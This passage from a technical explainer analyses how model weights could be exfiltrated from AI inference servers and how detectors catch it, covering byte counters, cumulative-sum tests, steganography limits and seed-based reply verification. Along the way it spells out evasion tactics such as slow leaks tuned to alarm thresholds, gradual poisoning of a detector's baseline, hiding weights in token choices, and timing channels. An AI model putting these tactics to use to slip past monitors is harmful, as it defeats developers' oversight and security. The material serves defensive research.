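Here M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the chance of discovery is p each day, the thief finishes undetected after T days with probability (1 − p)^T, as in Collins's model.

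The researchers assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and that a tenth of each reply carries hidden data. They set p at 0.1 per cent. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the thief gets 600 megabytes daily. The table shows the results of their formula for this case and for their three other kinds of use.

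| Each account's daily output | Time at full size | Chance of success | Time after 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 187.5 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| Text, image, audio and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

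In this model, a longer theft is more likely to be detected, so a larger file always helps the defender and a faster transfer always helps the thief. A thief who used 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000 would need 100 times as long but face the same 0.1 per cent risk each day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that greater activity might raise the chance of detection and that their model leaves this out. The daily risk, p, is also a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. At 1 per cent a day, the 83 per cent chance of success falls to 15 per cent.

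The hidden data in this scenario replace part of an ordinary reply, so they add no bytes to the traffic. A detector that counts bytes would register only the traffic of 200,000 customers reading ten pages a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the replies themselves.

### How small a stolen model can get

Companies compress their models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work straight away. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this makes the file, using two open models and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

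| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5% |

The paper describes the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression that doesn't reduce performance. This is slightly overstated, since the compression is nearer 14-fold and the model lost 1.6 points. The theft calculation uses 32-fold compression, which is higher than any setting in the table. At the nearest setting, the smaller model lost 8 points. The larger model lost 22 points at only about 10.5-fold compression, but the researchers gave it a twentieth as much repair training.

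Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than these two, and Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress better. They found that the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. However, they didn't run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, and small errors in the weights can still badly damage a model's abilities, so the 160-fold figure is a reason for concern but not a demonstrated result. An earlier workshop paper, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only "up to" 16-fold compression.

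The developer may also have already done some of the possible compression. A 1-terabyte file that stores each weight in one byte shrinks only 8-fold when compressed to one bit per weight, whereas a file with two bytes per weight shrinks 16-fold.

Attempts to make weights harder to compress have had little success so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger. They also tried changing the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but they describe an attack that gets around this. They were most hopeful about watermarks, which can show where and when a stolen copy was taken but don't help detect the theft in progress. Compression does give the defender another chance to detect the theft, because the thief has to run it on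 the breached server.

### When copying faster is riskier

The second model is a rough one, with invented figures, in which the daily risk depends on speed. Let S be the size of the file and r the amount copied per day, and suppose the daily risk is a × r^k, where a and k are constants. The copying lasts S/r days, so the total exposure, meaning the daily risks added together, is

(S/r) × a × r^k = a × S × r^(k−1)

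Suppose the daily risk of detection is proportional to the copying speed raised to the power k. The thief's chance of escaping detection is then about e^(−exposure), where exposure is the sum of the daily risks. If k is 0, the daily risk is the same at any speed, so copying faster improves the thief's chances, as in Brown and colleagues' model. If k is 1, speed makes no difference, because copying at half the speed halves the daily risk and doubles the number of days. Copying slowly helps the thief only if k is greater than 1.

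A detector with a fixed daily threshold can easily push k above 1. Take the service account from the first worked example, which averages 40 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 10, and a detector that raises an alarm above 80. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, a thief who adds to them faces these risks:

| Extra gigabytes per day | Days to copy 1 terabyte | Chance of an alarm each day | Chance of at least one alarm |
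|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.13% | 13% |
| 20 | 50 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 30 | 34 | 16% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 25 | 50% | Almost 100% |

Doubling the transfer rate from 10 to 20 gigabytes a day halves the duration but multiplies the daily risk of detection by 17, which corresponds to a k of about 4. The risk rises steeply because the alarm threshold is far into the tail of the bell curve, where a small shift in the average makes an extreme day much more likely.

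At the other extreme, when almost every day of copying would raise an alarm, the thief again has reason to copy quickly, because going faster adds little to the daily risk and the theft may finish before anyone responds. A fixed limit on outgoing bandwidth would prevent this.

Very slow copying also carries risk, because an intruder might be discovered for reasons unrelated to the transfer, such as a routine password change or a software update. If this background risk is p per day, the exposure becomes S × (p/r + a × r^(k−1)), which is lowest at an intermediate speed. Suppose p is 0.1 per cent and the daily risk from copying is also 0.1 per cent at 10 gigabytes a day, growing with the square of the speed. The thief then does best at 10 gigabytes a day, with an 82 per cent chance of copying 1 terabyte in 100 days. At half or twice that speed, the chance is 78 per cent.

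Even at the thief's best speed, exposure to detection is proportional to file size. A 2-terabyte file lowers the thief's chance of success to 67 per cent, while compressing a 1-terabyte file 16-fold raises it to almost 99 per cent.

### Adding the days together

A detector that evaluates each day separately ignores useful information. Twenty slightly busy days in a row may be much more unusual than one very busy day. The third model therefore compares the total data sent during the theft with the total the defender expected. Its figures are also invented.

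Suppose the defender knows the true average of normal traffic, and the daily variation around it has standard deviation σ and is independent from day to day. Over T days, the random ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is σ × √T rather than σ × T. A leak of size S doesn't cancel. It exceeds the expected total by

z = S / (σ × √T)

standard deviations. To keep the expected excess below a chosen z, the thief has to spread the copying over at least T = (S/(zσ))² days. With z set at 3, the required times are:

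| Amount to send | σ = 50 gigabytes | σ = 2 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 44 days | 76 years |
| 62.5 gigabytes (1 terabyte compressed 16-fold) | Under a day | 108.5 days |

In this model, doubling the size of the file quadruples the time needed, so size helps the defender more than it does when the daily risk is fixed. Compression likewise helps the thief more, since a 16-fold reduction in size cuts the time by a factor of 256. The steadiness of an account's traffic matters just as much as file size, and the two columns differ by a factor of 625 because one account's traffic varies 25 times as much as the other's.

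A cautious thief would need longer than these times. When the expected excess is 3 standard deviations, random variation will push the total over the threshold about half the time. To cut the chance of an alarm at the end to about 2 per cent, the thief would have to keep the expected excess to 1 standard deviation. That takes nine times as long, or 400 days at the higher σ and 684 years at the lower one.

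A threshold of 3 also causes too many false alarms in a large fleet, about 13 for each check of 10,000 machines. Raising the threshold to 5 almost eliminates false alarms if the totals follow a bell curve, but it shortens the required times to 16 days and 27 years.

### Cumulative-sum tests

The calculation assumes that the defender knows which day the theft began and adds up the traffic from then on, but in practice the defender doesn't know the starting day. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) for this situation. It keeps a running total of suspicious excess traffic and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

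Suppose the defender wants to catch a leak of about 5 gigabytes a day from the account that averages 40. The test subtracts the average plus half the leak, 42.5 gigabytes, from each day's traffic and adds the result to the running total. The total falls by an average of 2.5 gigabytes a day in normal traffic and rises by an average of 2.5 during the leak. If the account sends 48, 39, 51 and 46 gigabytes on four successive days, the running total goes to 5.5, 2, 10.5 and 14. None of these days comes near the earlier threshold of 80 gigabytes, but if the excess continues, the total will eventually cross the alarm line.

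*LPD Communication*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), compares tests of this kind with the Shewhart test, which looks only at the latest observation. The paper is about hidden radio transmission, where the sender faces a problem similar to a thief's. The sender chooses a power level and a duration, and tries to stop before the listener's alarm goes off. Weaker signals take longer to detect, so the sender can transmit for longer, but sends less at a time.

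Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculated how much an adversary can take if it knows how the test is set. If γ is the average time between false alarms, μ the daily leak in standard deviations and h the height of the alarm line, then:

- γ = (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1)
- average delay before a real alarm = (2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

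The formulas are exact for traffic that varies continuously and approximate for daily totals. With one false alarm per machine every 1,000 days, they give the following results for machines with different amounts of daily variation.

| Daily leak, as a share of σ | Average days to alarm | Average taken if σ = 50 GB | Average taken if σ = 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 520 GB | 21 GB |
| 0.5 | 31 | 780 GB | 31 GB |
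| 0.1 | 243 | 1,210 GB | 49 GB |
| 0.05 | 431 | 1,080 GB | 43 GB |
| 0.01 | 818 | 410 GB | 16 GB |

The cumulative sum takes 31 days on average to catch a leak of half a standard deviation a day. A daily threshold with the same rate of false alarms would take about 208 days. The thief therefore gets about a seventh as much data under the cumulative sum as under the daily threshold.

Slowing down helps the thief only up to a point. At moderate speeds, halving the rate of theft more than doubles the time before the alarm, so the total taken goes up. At very low speeds, the alarm comes at about the time a false alarm would have come anyway, so slowing down further only reduces the total. The most a thief can expect to take in this example is about 24 standard deviations' worth of traffic, or 49 gigabytes on the steadier machine. That is far less than 1 terabyte but not much less than the 62.5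 gigabytes left after 16-fold compression.

These detection delays are optimistic because they are for a test tuned to the thief's actual speed. The defender can run several tests tuned to different speeds, but each one adds false alarms.

Ramtin and colleagues show that the most a thief can expect to take grows with the square root of γ, so a test that raises fewer false alarms also lets the thief take more. At one false alarm per machine every 1,000 days, a company with 10,000 machines would get ten a day. Cutting that to one a day requires raising γ to 10,000 days, which increases this maximum to 3.8 terabytes on the erratic machine and 154 gigabytes on the steady one.

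A second paper by Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proves that an adversary can make the test ineffective by making the leak smaller as the defender makes false alarms rarer. With a small enough leak, the average detection delay grows in proportion to γ, the average time to a false alarm. The proof applies to separate observations, such as daily totals. A classical result by Gary Lorden is more encouraging, but it assumes a leak of fixed size. In that case the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so the defender can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay.

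Adding up evidence has some experimental support. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested it on four open models' replies, in which an attacker had hidden data. When the attacker couldn't see the random numbers the model used to choose its words, the test caught every leak, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An alarm that judged each token separately missed all of these leaks and went off on every benign sequence. But some attackers who could see the random numbers and hid very little in each reply remained undetected after 250 replies.

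### The square-root law

The square root in these formulas also appears in research on steganography, the hiding of data inside ordinary-looking content. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) states as a law that the amount of data someone can safely hide grows with the square root of the space available.

In the simplest version, a sender changes the pattern at m places in a string of n random bits. The total effect of the changes grows in proportion to m, while the random variation in the string grows only with √n. If m grows faster than √n, a detector can therefore reach any desired accuracy on a long enough string, but if m grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. Changes made at a fixed rate, however low, eventually become detectable because m then grows in proportion to n.

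Similarly, the amount of data a thief can send past a byte counter unnoticed grows with √T, where T is the number of days, although the traffic that hides it grows with T. A thief who takes four times as long can therefore steal only twice as much without standing out.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested how easily four detection methods could find messages of various sizes hidden in digital media, and the results closely matched the law. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) proves a version for network traffic, which is closer to weight theft. If packets leave at random times at an average rate λ, a sender can secretly insert a number of extra packets proportional to √(λT) over a period T. For a server that sends a billion packets a day for 100 days, the square root of the total is about 316,000, and that many 1,500-byte packets would carry less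 than half a gigabyte. The real limit could be several times more or less, since the law doesn't fix the constant and real traffic is much burstier than in the model.

The same paper shows that detection depends on where the monitor is placed. If an accomplice removes the extra packets before the traffic reaches the monitor, it receives only the original packets and can't detect anything.

Detection also depends on what the defender measures. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) proves a square-root law for extra jobs that someone slips into a server's queue. An observer who counts the jobs in each busy period can detect the intrusion at least as well as one who times the busy periods. This suggests that a developer should log the number of requests as well as how busy its machines are.

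But the law has exceptions. Someone who can imitate normal content perfectly can hide an amount of data that grows in proportion to the available space. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfect imitation is unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because neither side fully knows what normal looks like. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the law isn't universal, because some respectable models allow much more data to be hidden. A thief who adds bytes to a link can't imitate its normal volume perfectly unless other traffic shrinks to make room, but one who replaces part of the model's replies, as in Brown and colleagues' scenario, doesn't have this problem.

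### How the ideal case breaks down

The 76-year figure depends on assumptions that no real network meets. At that pace the thief would send about 36 megabytes a day from a machine whose traffic normally varies by 2 gigabytes. To detect this, the defender would have to know the machine's true average to within about 12 megabytes a day and be sure that average never changed for an innocent reason.

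The next table changes one assumption at a time, using invented figures and keeping z at 3.

| Condition | 1 TB, σ = 50 GB | 1 TB, σ = 2 GB | 62.5 GB, σ = 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal case | 44 days | 76 years | 108.5 days |
| Average estimated from 60 days of traffic | 30 days | 3.5 years | 56 days |
| Busy and quiet periods persist (β = 0.4) | 11 days | 1.6 years | 19 days |
| Detector can look back only 90 days | 44 days | 4.3 years | 99 days |
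| Ten exits, each scored separately | Under a day | 278 days | About a day |
| Ten exits, scored together | 4.4 days | 7.6 years | 11 days |

Estimating the average from 60 days of logs introduces an error of σ/√60 per day. This error is the same every day, so it doesn't cancel over time as daily variation does. Over a long theft, the uncertainty in the total therefore grows with T instead of √T, and so does the amount the thief can take. Huang and colleagues list related exceptions to the square-root law in radio, including a listener who is unsure how strong the background noise is or when a transmission might start. Real drift in traffic is a bigger problem than estimation error. If the number of customers grows by 1 per cent a month, a service that sends 1 terabyte a day will send an extra 10 gigabytes a day after one month, far more than a slow thief needs.

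Correlation between days weakens the detector because busy periods last longer and are offset less by quiet ones. The effect is limited if each day depends only on the last few, and Ker describes a proof that the square-root law still holds for content with this kind of short memory. Self-similar traffic has a much longer memory. With the illustrative β used earlier, the standard deviation of the total grows with T^0.8 instead of T^0.5, and the 76 years shrink to less than two.

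Short log retention is the easiest problem to fix. A company that deletes detailed logs after 90 days can't add up traffic over a longer period, so it can't distinguish a leak that lasts four years from one that lasts three months. But a cumulative-sum test needs only one running number for each machine, which takes almost no storage. Analysts would still need older logs to find out what caused an alarm.

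If the detector scores each exit separately, a thief who spreads the theft over ten exits sends a tenth of the data through each and cuts the required time by a factor of 100. If the detector adds the exits together, the time falls only by a factor of 10, but a thief who uses a single exit can then hide in the variation of all ten. Ker describes this as a game in which the thief chooses how to spread the data and the defender chooses how to combine the evidence. In 2010 researchers had solved only a few special cases and knew of no good general way to combine the evidence. The exits of a real service also tend to get busy at the same time, so their variations cancel less than they do in the table's calculations.

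### Teaching the detector that theft is normal

Retraining a detector to keep up with drift gives a patient thief a way to change what it treats as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using traffic from Abilene, a network with 12 main sites. Their detector, retrained every week, learned the main patterns in how traffic on different links rose and fell together, and flagged whatever those patterns didn't explain.

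The attacker in the experiment wanted to send a flood of traffic without raising an alarm. During the week before the flood, one compromised site sent junk traffic along the route the flood would use, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. The detector missed 4 per cent of floods when trained on clean data, and 24 per cent when the junk had increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10 per cent. An attacker who instead increased the traffic gradually, by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection.

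These attacks were floods rather than thefts, and the results apply to one kind of detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), by the same group, presents a defence for that detector. The basic weakness is more general, though, and a thief may not need junk traffic because the stolen data can serve the same purpose.

Suppose the account normally sends 40 gigabytes a day, and its detector retrains every week and tolerates 5 per cent growth. A thief takes 2 gigabytes a day in the first week, about 4 in the second and about 6 in the third. By the eleventh week the thief has copied 1 terabyte, and no week has looked much busier than the one before. If the baseline had stayed fixed and the detector had added up the excess, the thief would have needed three years to copy the same amount while staying below z = 3.

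Since a fixed baseline goes out of date, one compromise is to keep an old baseline alongside the current one. The current baseline would catch sudden changes, and the old one would show how far traffic had moved over a year, which someone could compare with the growth in customers. Both would fail if the thief was active from the start. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that their test's guarantee against false alarms depends on calibrating it while the server is known to be clean. The guarantee also requires the model, software and mix of requests to stay the same afterwards.

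### When size favours the defender

A file's large size helps the defender only if it is large compared with the traffic the defender can't explain. On a research cluster, where σ may be hundreds of gigabytes, a thief could move even an uncompressed terabyte out within days without it standing out, and adding up the excess traffic wouldn't help much.

Brown and colleagues describe inference servers as more promising because they do one predictable job, but warn that the load varies a lot. Comparing bytes with tokens, as suggested earlier for a weight enclave, removes much of that variation. Detection depends on the variation that remains, and reducing it by a factor of 16 exactly offsets 16-fold compression.

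Predicting traffic from tokens also makes the baseline harder to poison, because a thief who sends extra bytes doesn't change the number of tokens that customers received. This works only if the token count comes from a system the thief doesn't control. The defender also has to monitor every network exit and keep the running total for as long as the model is worth stealing. Outgoing bandwidth has to be limited enough that a thief can't finish copying the weights before the tests accumulate enough evidence.

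Suppose the defender wants a theft that stays below z = 3 to take at least a year, by which time a newer model may have replaced the stolen one. By the formula, the unexplained variation across all exits must then be under about 17 gigabytes a day for a 1-terabyte file, or 1.1 gigabytes a day for a 62.5-gigabyte file. The inference service in the earlier example sent about 400 gigabytes of text a day, so its owner would have to predict the daily total to within about 4 per cent for the larger file and a quarter of 1 per cent for the smaller one. Predicting to within 4 per cent seems achievable for a stable service, but a quarter of 1 per cent would be very hard to maintain, because a small change in how the service packages its replies could shift the total by more than that.

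## Checking a model's replies for hidden weights

A byte counter can't detect weights hidden inside a model's ordinary replies, so a developer has to check the replies themselves. The developer can restrict most other routes out of an inference server, but the server has to send text to customers. Rinberg and colleagues note that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres.

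A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most sentences could continue naturally in several ways, so a thief who controls the server could use the stolen data instead of chance to choose between plausible tokens. The replies would still read like normal answers, but an accomplice with a customer account could recover the data from them.

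### Filters that read only the text

The simplest defence is to have the gateway pass only text, and only in answer to a logged request, so that a thief can't just attach the weights as a file.

The thief could still send the weights as a string of meaningless tokens. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed catching this with a small language model that reads everything the servers send out and measures its perplexity, which is how much the text surprises the model. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

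perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the small model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would have a perplexity of about 150,000 or more, so raw weights would stand out immediately.

False alarms matter little because the developer can limit the volume of flagged text instead of investigating it. Karvonen calculates that if 100 megabytes of flagged output left each day, a thief would need 20,000 days to send 2 terabytes in that output. Images and audio would be harder to filter, according to the post.

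The filter fails once the hidden data look like natural language, and a better filter wouldn't solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that assumes only that ordinary cryptography works. It shows that for any practical filter, some method of hiding data produces text that the filter flags barely more often than ordinary text. But a result that follows from Claude Shannon's source coding theorem limits how much a sender can hide. Text can't hide more information than its unpredictability allows, and text that has to pass for ordinary can't be much less predictable than ordinary text. The defender can therefore reduce how much a sender can hide by making ordinary replies more predictable, at least to someone who knows how the server produced them.

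### Rerunning a reply with the same random numbers

A sampler's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed. Anyone who has the prompt, the model and the seed can recompute which token the sampler should have picked at each position. Rinberg and colleagues based their check on this recomputation.

The gateway between the server and its customers logs each prompt, reply and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged replies at random and feeds each one, with its prompt, through the model in a single pass. This gives the probabilities at every position and processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as generating the reply again. It also avoids a problem with regeneration, where one differing token would change everything after it.

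Even an honest server's reply won't always match the recomputed one perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a graphics chip may change the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95 per cent of the points in the resulting tree of replies had only one continuation. On their own machine, with Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 99.8 per cent.

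The verifier therefore asks how likely rounding noise was to produce the token that the server sent. In the sampling method they tested, the sampler adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the highest total. Let Δ be the gap between the winning total and the total of the token actually sent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write the score as

score = ln Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

where σ is the assumed size of the noise and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If the server sent the winning token, Δ is 0 and the score is about −0.69. With σ at 1 and a threshold of −5, a token passes if its total is within about 3.5 of the winner's.

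About 0.1 per cent of honestly chosen tokens from one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, still got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a check on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random numbers were used. A token that passes the threshold is "safe". One that fails is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices (roughly the top eight in the main results) and "dangerous" otherwise.

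### A limit on what passing replies can carry

The researchers defined a game between two thieves, a sender inside the server and a receiver outside, and a warden who inspects the replies, without assuming a particular way of hiding the data. The sender gets a seed and a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and writes a reply. If the warden flags the reply, the thieves lose. Otherwise, they win if the receiver reconstructs the string exactly from the reply. A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest replies and no pair of thieves can do much better than guessing the string.

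The number of replies the warden would accept limits how much the sender can leak. If the warden would accept only 1,024 different replies to a prompt, the sender can convey only one of 1,024 messages, which is 10 bits, however clever the code. The same applies to each token. The sender can convey one bit where the warden would accept two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one. A suspicious token carries at most three bits if the warden limits it to eight choices. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the leak. The proof gives no useful limit on false alarms, so the researchers had to measure those.

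The ceiling holds only if several other things are true:

- The verification server runs the right code, and the thief can't use it as another way out.
- The logs record exactly what left the building, and nobody can alter them afterwards.
- The thief can't predict or influence which replies the verifier will check.
- The thief can't choose the seed or keep retrying until a convenient one comes up.
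- The replies are the only way out of the server, with no signals in their timing, for example.

The paper is inconsistent about whether customers may choose the seed. Its main threat model allows it, but an appendix rules it out because a thief who controls the random numbers can hide data in replies that pass every check. The appendix's rule is safer for a developer to follow.

### Results on four open models

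Rinberg and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. Their main result is that Qwen3-30B-A3B replies that passed the check could carry less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum of hidden data, which they describe as a slowdown of more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one. Results were only slightly worse with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

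The paper gives two false alarm rates for this result: below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, in the abstract, and 10⁻² per cent, or 1 in 10,000, in the introduction. No results table settles which is right, but the graphs show the rate in per cent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues also take it to be 1 in 10,000 in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), so the abstract probably omits a per cent sign. The rate counts only dangerous tokens, and the test had at most 250,000 honest tokens, so it rests on about 25 false flags.

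The 200-fold figure overstates the method's practical benefit because it is measured against a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, which a thief could reach only by sending gibberish that a perplexity filter would catch. The 0.5 per cent that remains is about 0.09 bits per token. One of the paper's examples of natural-looking hidden text carries one bit per token, and compared with that the slowdown is about 12-fold. However, a real thief would probably achieve less than 0.09 bits per token, because that ceiling assumes that the receiver knows the seed and can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly.

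How long a theft takes also depends on how much text the thief controls. The service in the earlier enclave example produces a million tokens a second. At 0.09 bits per token, it could leak about 1 gigabyte a day, so 1 terabyte would take nearly three years. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that produces 400 times as many tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, it could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send 1 terabyte in under three days. That is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the thief controls every reply. Still, a developer can't assume a leak would be slow without knowing how many servers an intruder could take over.

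### From flagged tokens to an alarm

Suppose the million-token service sends about 173 million replies a day, each 500 tokens long, and the verifier checks one reply in 10,000. It would then score 8.64 million tokens a day. At a rate of 1 false flag per 10,000 tokens, it would flag about 864 honest tokens a day, spread over roughly 840 replies. At a rate of 1 per cent, it would flag at least one honest token in nearly every reply it checked. Because thefts are so rare, an alarm triggered by any single dangerous token would be almost worthless at either rate.

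This helps explain why the token-by-token alarm that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested went off on every benign sequence. Even if the alarm wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 tokens, it would flag about seven of the roughly 70,000 in their honest test set for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The developer could instead compare each day's total with the expected number. If false flags are independent, a count that averages 864 has a standard deviation of about 29, so an alarm set at 1,010 would almost never go off by chance. A leak that added a third to the count would set it off the same day. But a thief who knows the rule will avoid dangerous tokens altogether, so the test also has to add up smaller deviations.

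The test that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed does this by betting against the server's honesty. In an invented example, 20 per cent of honest replies contain a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding. The evidence against the server is a score that starts at 1, triples with each reply that contains such a mismatch, and halves with each reply that doesn't. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the test runs. If a thief raises the share of mismatched replies to 60 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about 14 replies. The real test averages seven such bets, each for a different size of mismatch, and its overall chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

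The test worked well against thieves who couldn't see the seed. The next table covers thieves who could see it and changed tokens only where two were nearly tied. It shows the share of leaks the test caught within 250 replies, with the leak rate in bits per token in brackets.

| Model | Honest replies with any mismatch | Slow leak | Medium leak | Fast leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
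| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. They produced three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the other two, including large ones, which made it easier for the thief to hide stolen weights. The researchers caution that four models can't show whether the design itself is the cause. The result is still discouraging, since most frontier models are of this type. The tests also ran one request at a time, so a busy server might produce more honest mismatches.

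However, 250 replies is a tiny sample for a large service. A longer test might catch some of these leaks, but only if the thief caused more mismatches than the test allows. The researchers had to make that allowance generous because they set it from just 125 honest replies per model, whereas a developer could calibrate on far more.

Keeping the seed away from software that an intruder is likely to control would help more. Withholding token probabilities from customers would too, because the receivers in these experiments needed them to decode the data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces already withhold them, but that a thief could still use a slower code.

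Random checks need not cover much traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of replies carry hidden data, checking 460 gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does, whatever the total volume. But a check may fail to recognise the hidden data, and the verifier would need 12,460 checks to be equally sure of including 100 such replies. The researchers also suggest holding replies back until they pass and regenerating any that fail. A false alarm would then cause a short delay instead of taking up an analyst's time, but the verifier would have to check every reply.

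### Why a process that can be rerun is easier to monitor

Brown and colleagues noted that an inference server does one predictable job. A verifier that reruns the job makes fuller use of that predictability than an anomaly detector can, because it doesn't need a baseline for what customers usually ask. If someone requests a page of random digits for the first time, a perplexity filter may well flag the answer, but the verifier can reproduce it from the seed like any other.

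This removes much of what makes intrusion detection an open-world task. An honest reply is still correct when users raise new subjects or demand surges. If the developer calibrates the verifier on a clean server, a thief can't gradually train it to treat theft as normal. The scoring also depends more on a known calculation than on machine learning, so the method's success is weak evidence about detectors that have to learn what normal activity looks like.

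An alarm still doesn't prove theft, because the same check also picks up software faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the scoring method, reports that the method reliably detects misconfigured models from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Companies therefore have an everyday reason to run the check, but most alarms would probably come from bugs.

### Removing the noise

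The remaining leak exists because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences aren't random. Two runs gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same chip type, software, model format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and these have become rare.

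Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, it reproduced the chips' results exactly. A developer with spare chips of the right type could do without this software and would only need to log the number of simultaneous requests at each step and a few settings that seldom change.

With exact replay, the verifier could accept only one token at each position, so no data could be hidden in the choice of tokens, and a single mismatch would be a serious warning. This works only if the thief can't falsify the extra log entries. The imitation software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from makers other than Nvidia, although repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia chips did match exactly. Many services also speed up their models by having a smaller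 model draft the text. Rinberg and colleagues expect their method to extend to this but didn't test it, and some versions of drafting accept a wider range of tokens, which would allow more hidden data.

### Exits the check doesn't cover

Verifying replies does not protect against a thief who copies the weights from a backup, a developer's machine or the storage system. An intruder who also controls the verifier can make it approve everything. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the verifier almost completely, which is practical because it can work slowly and needs to send out little more than its verdicts. If the developer suspects that an intruder has altered the current code, the verifier could run a version from before the break-in.

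An inference server can also signal by timing its replies or faking failures. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that releases data on a fixed schedule to suppress timing signals. They estimate that faked failures in their 200,000-chip cluster could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too little to steal a model but enough to send an encryption key. A thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights could then decrypt it.

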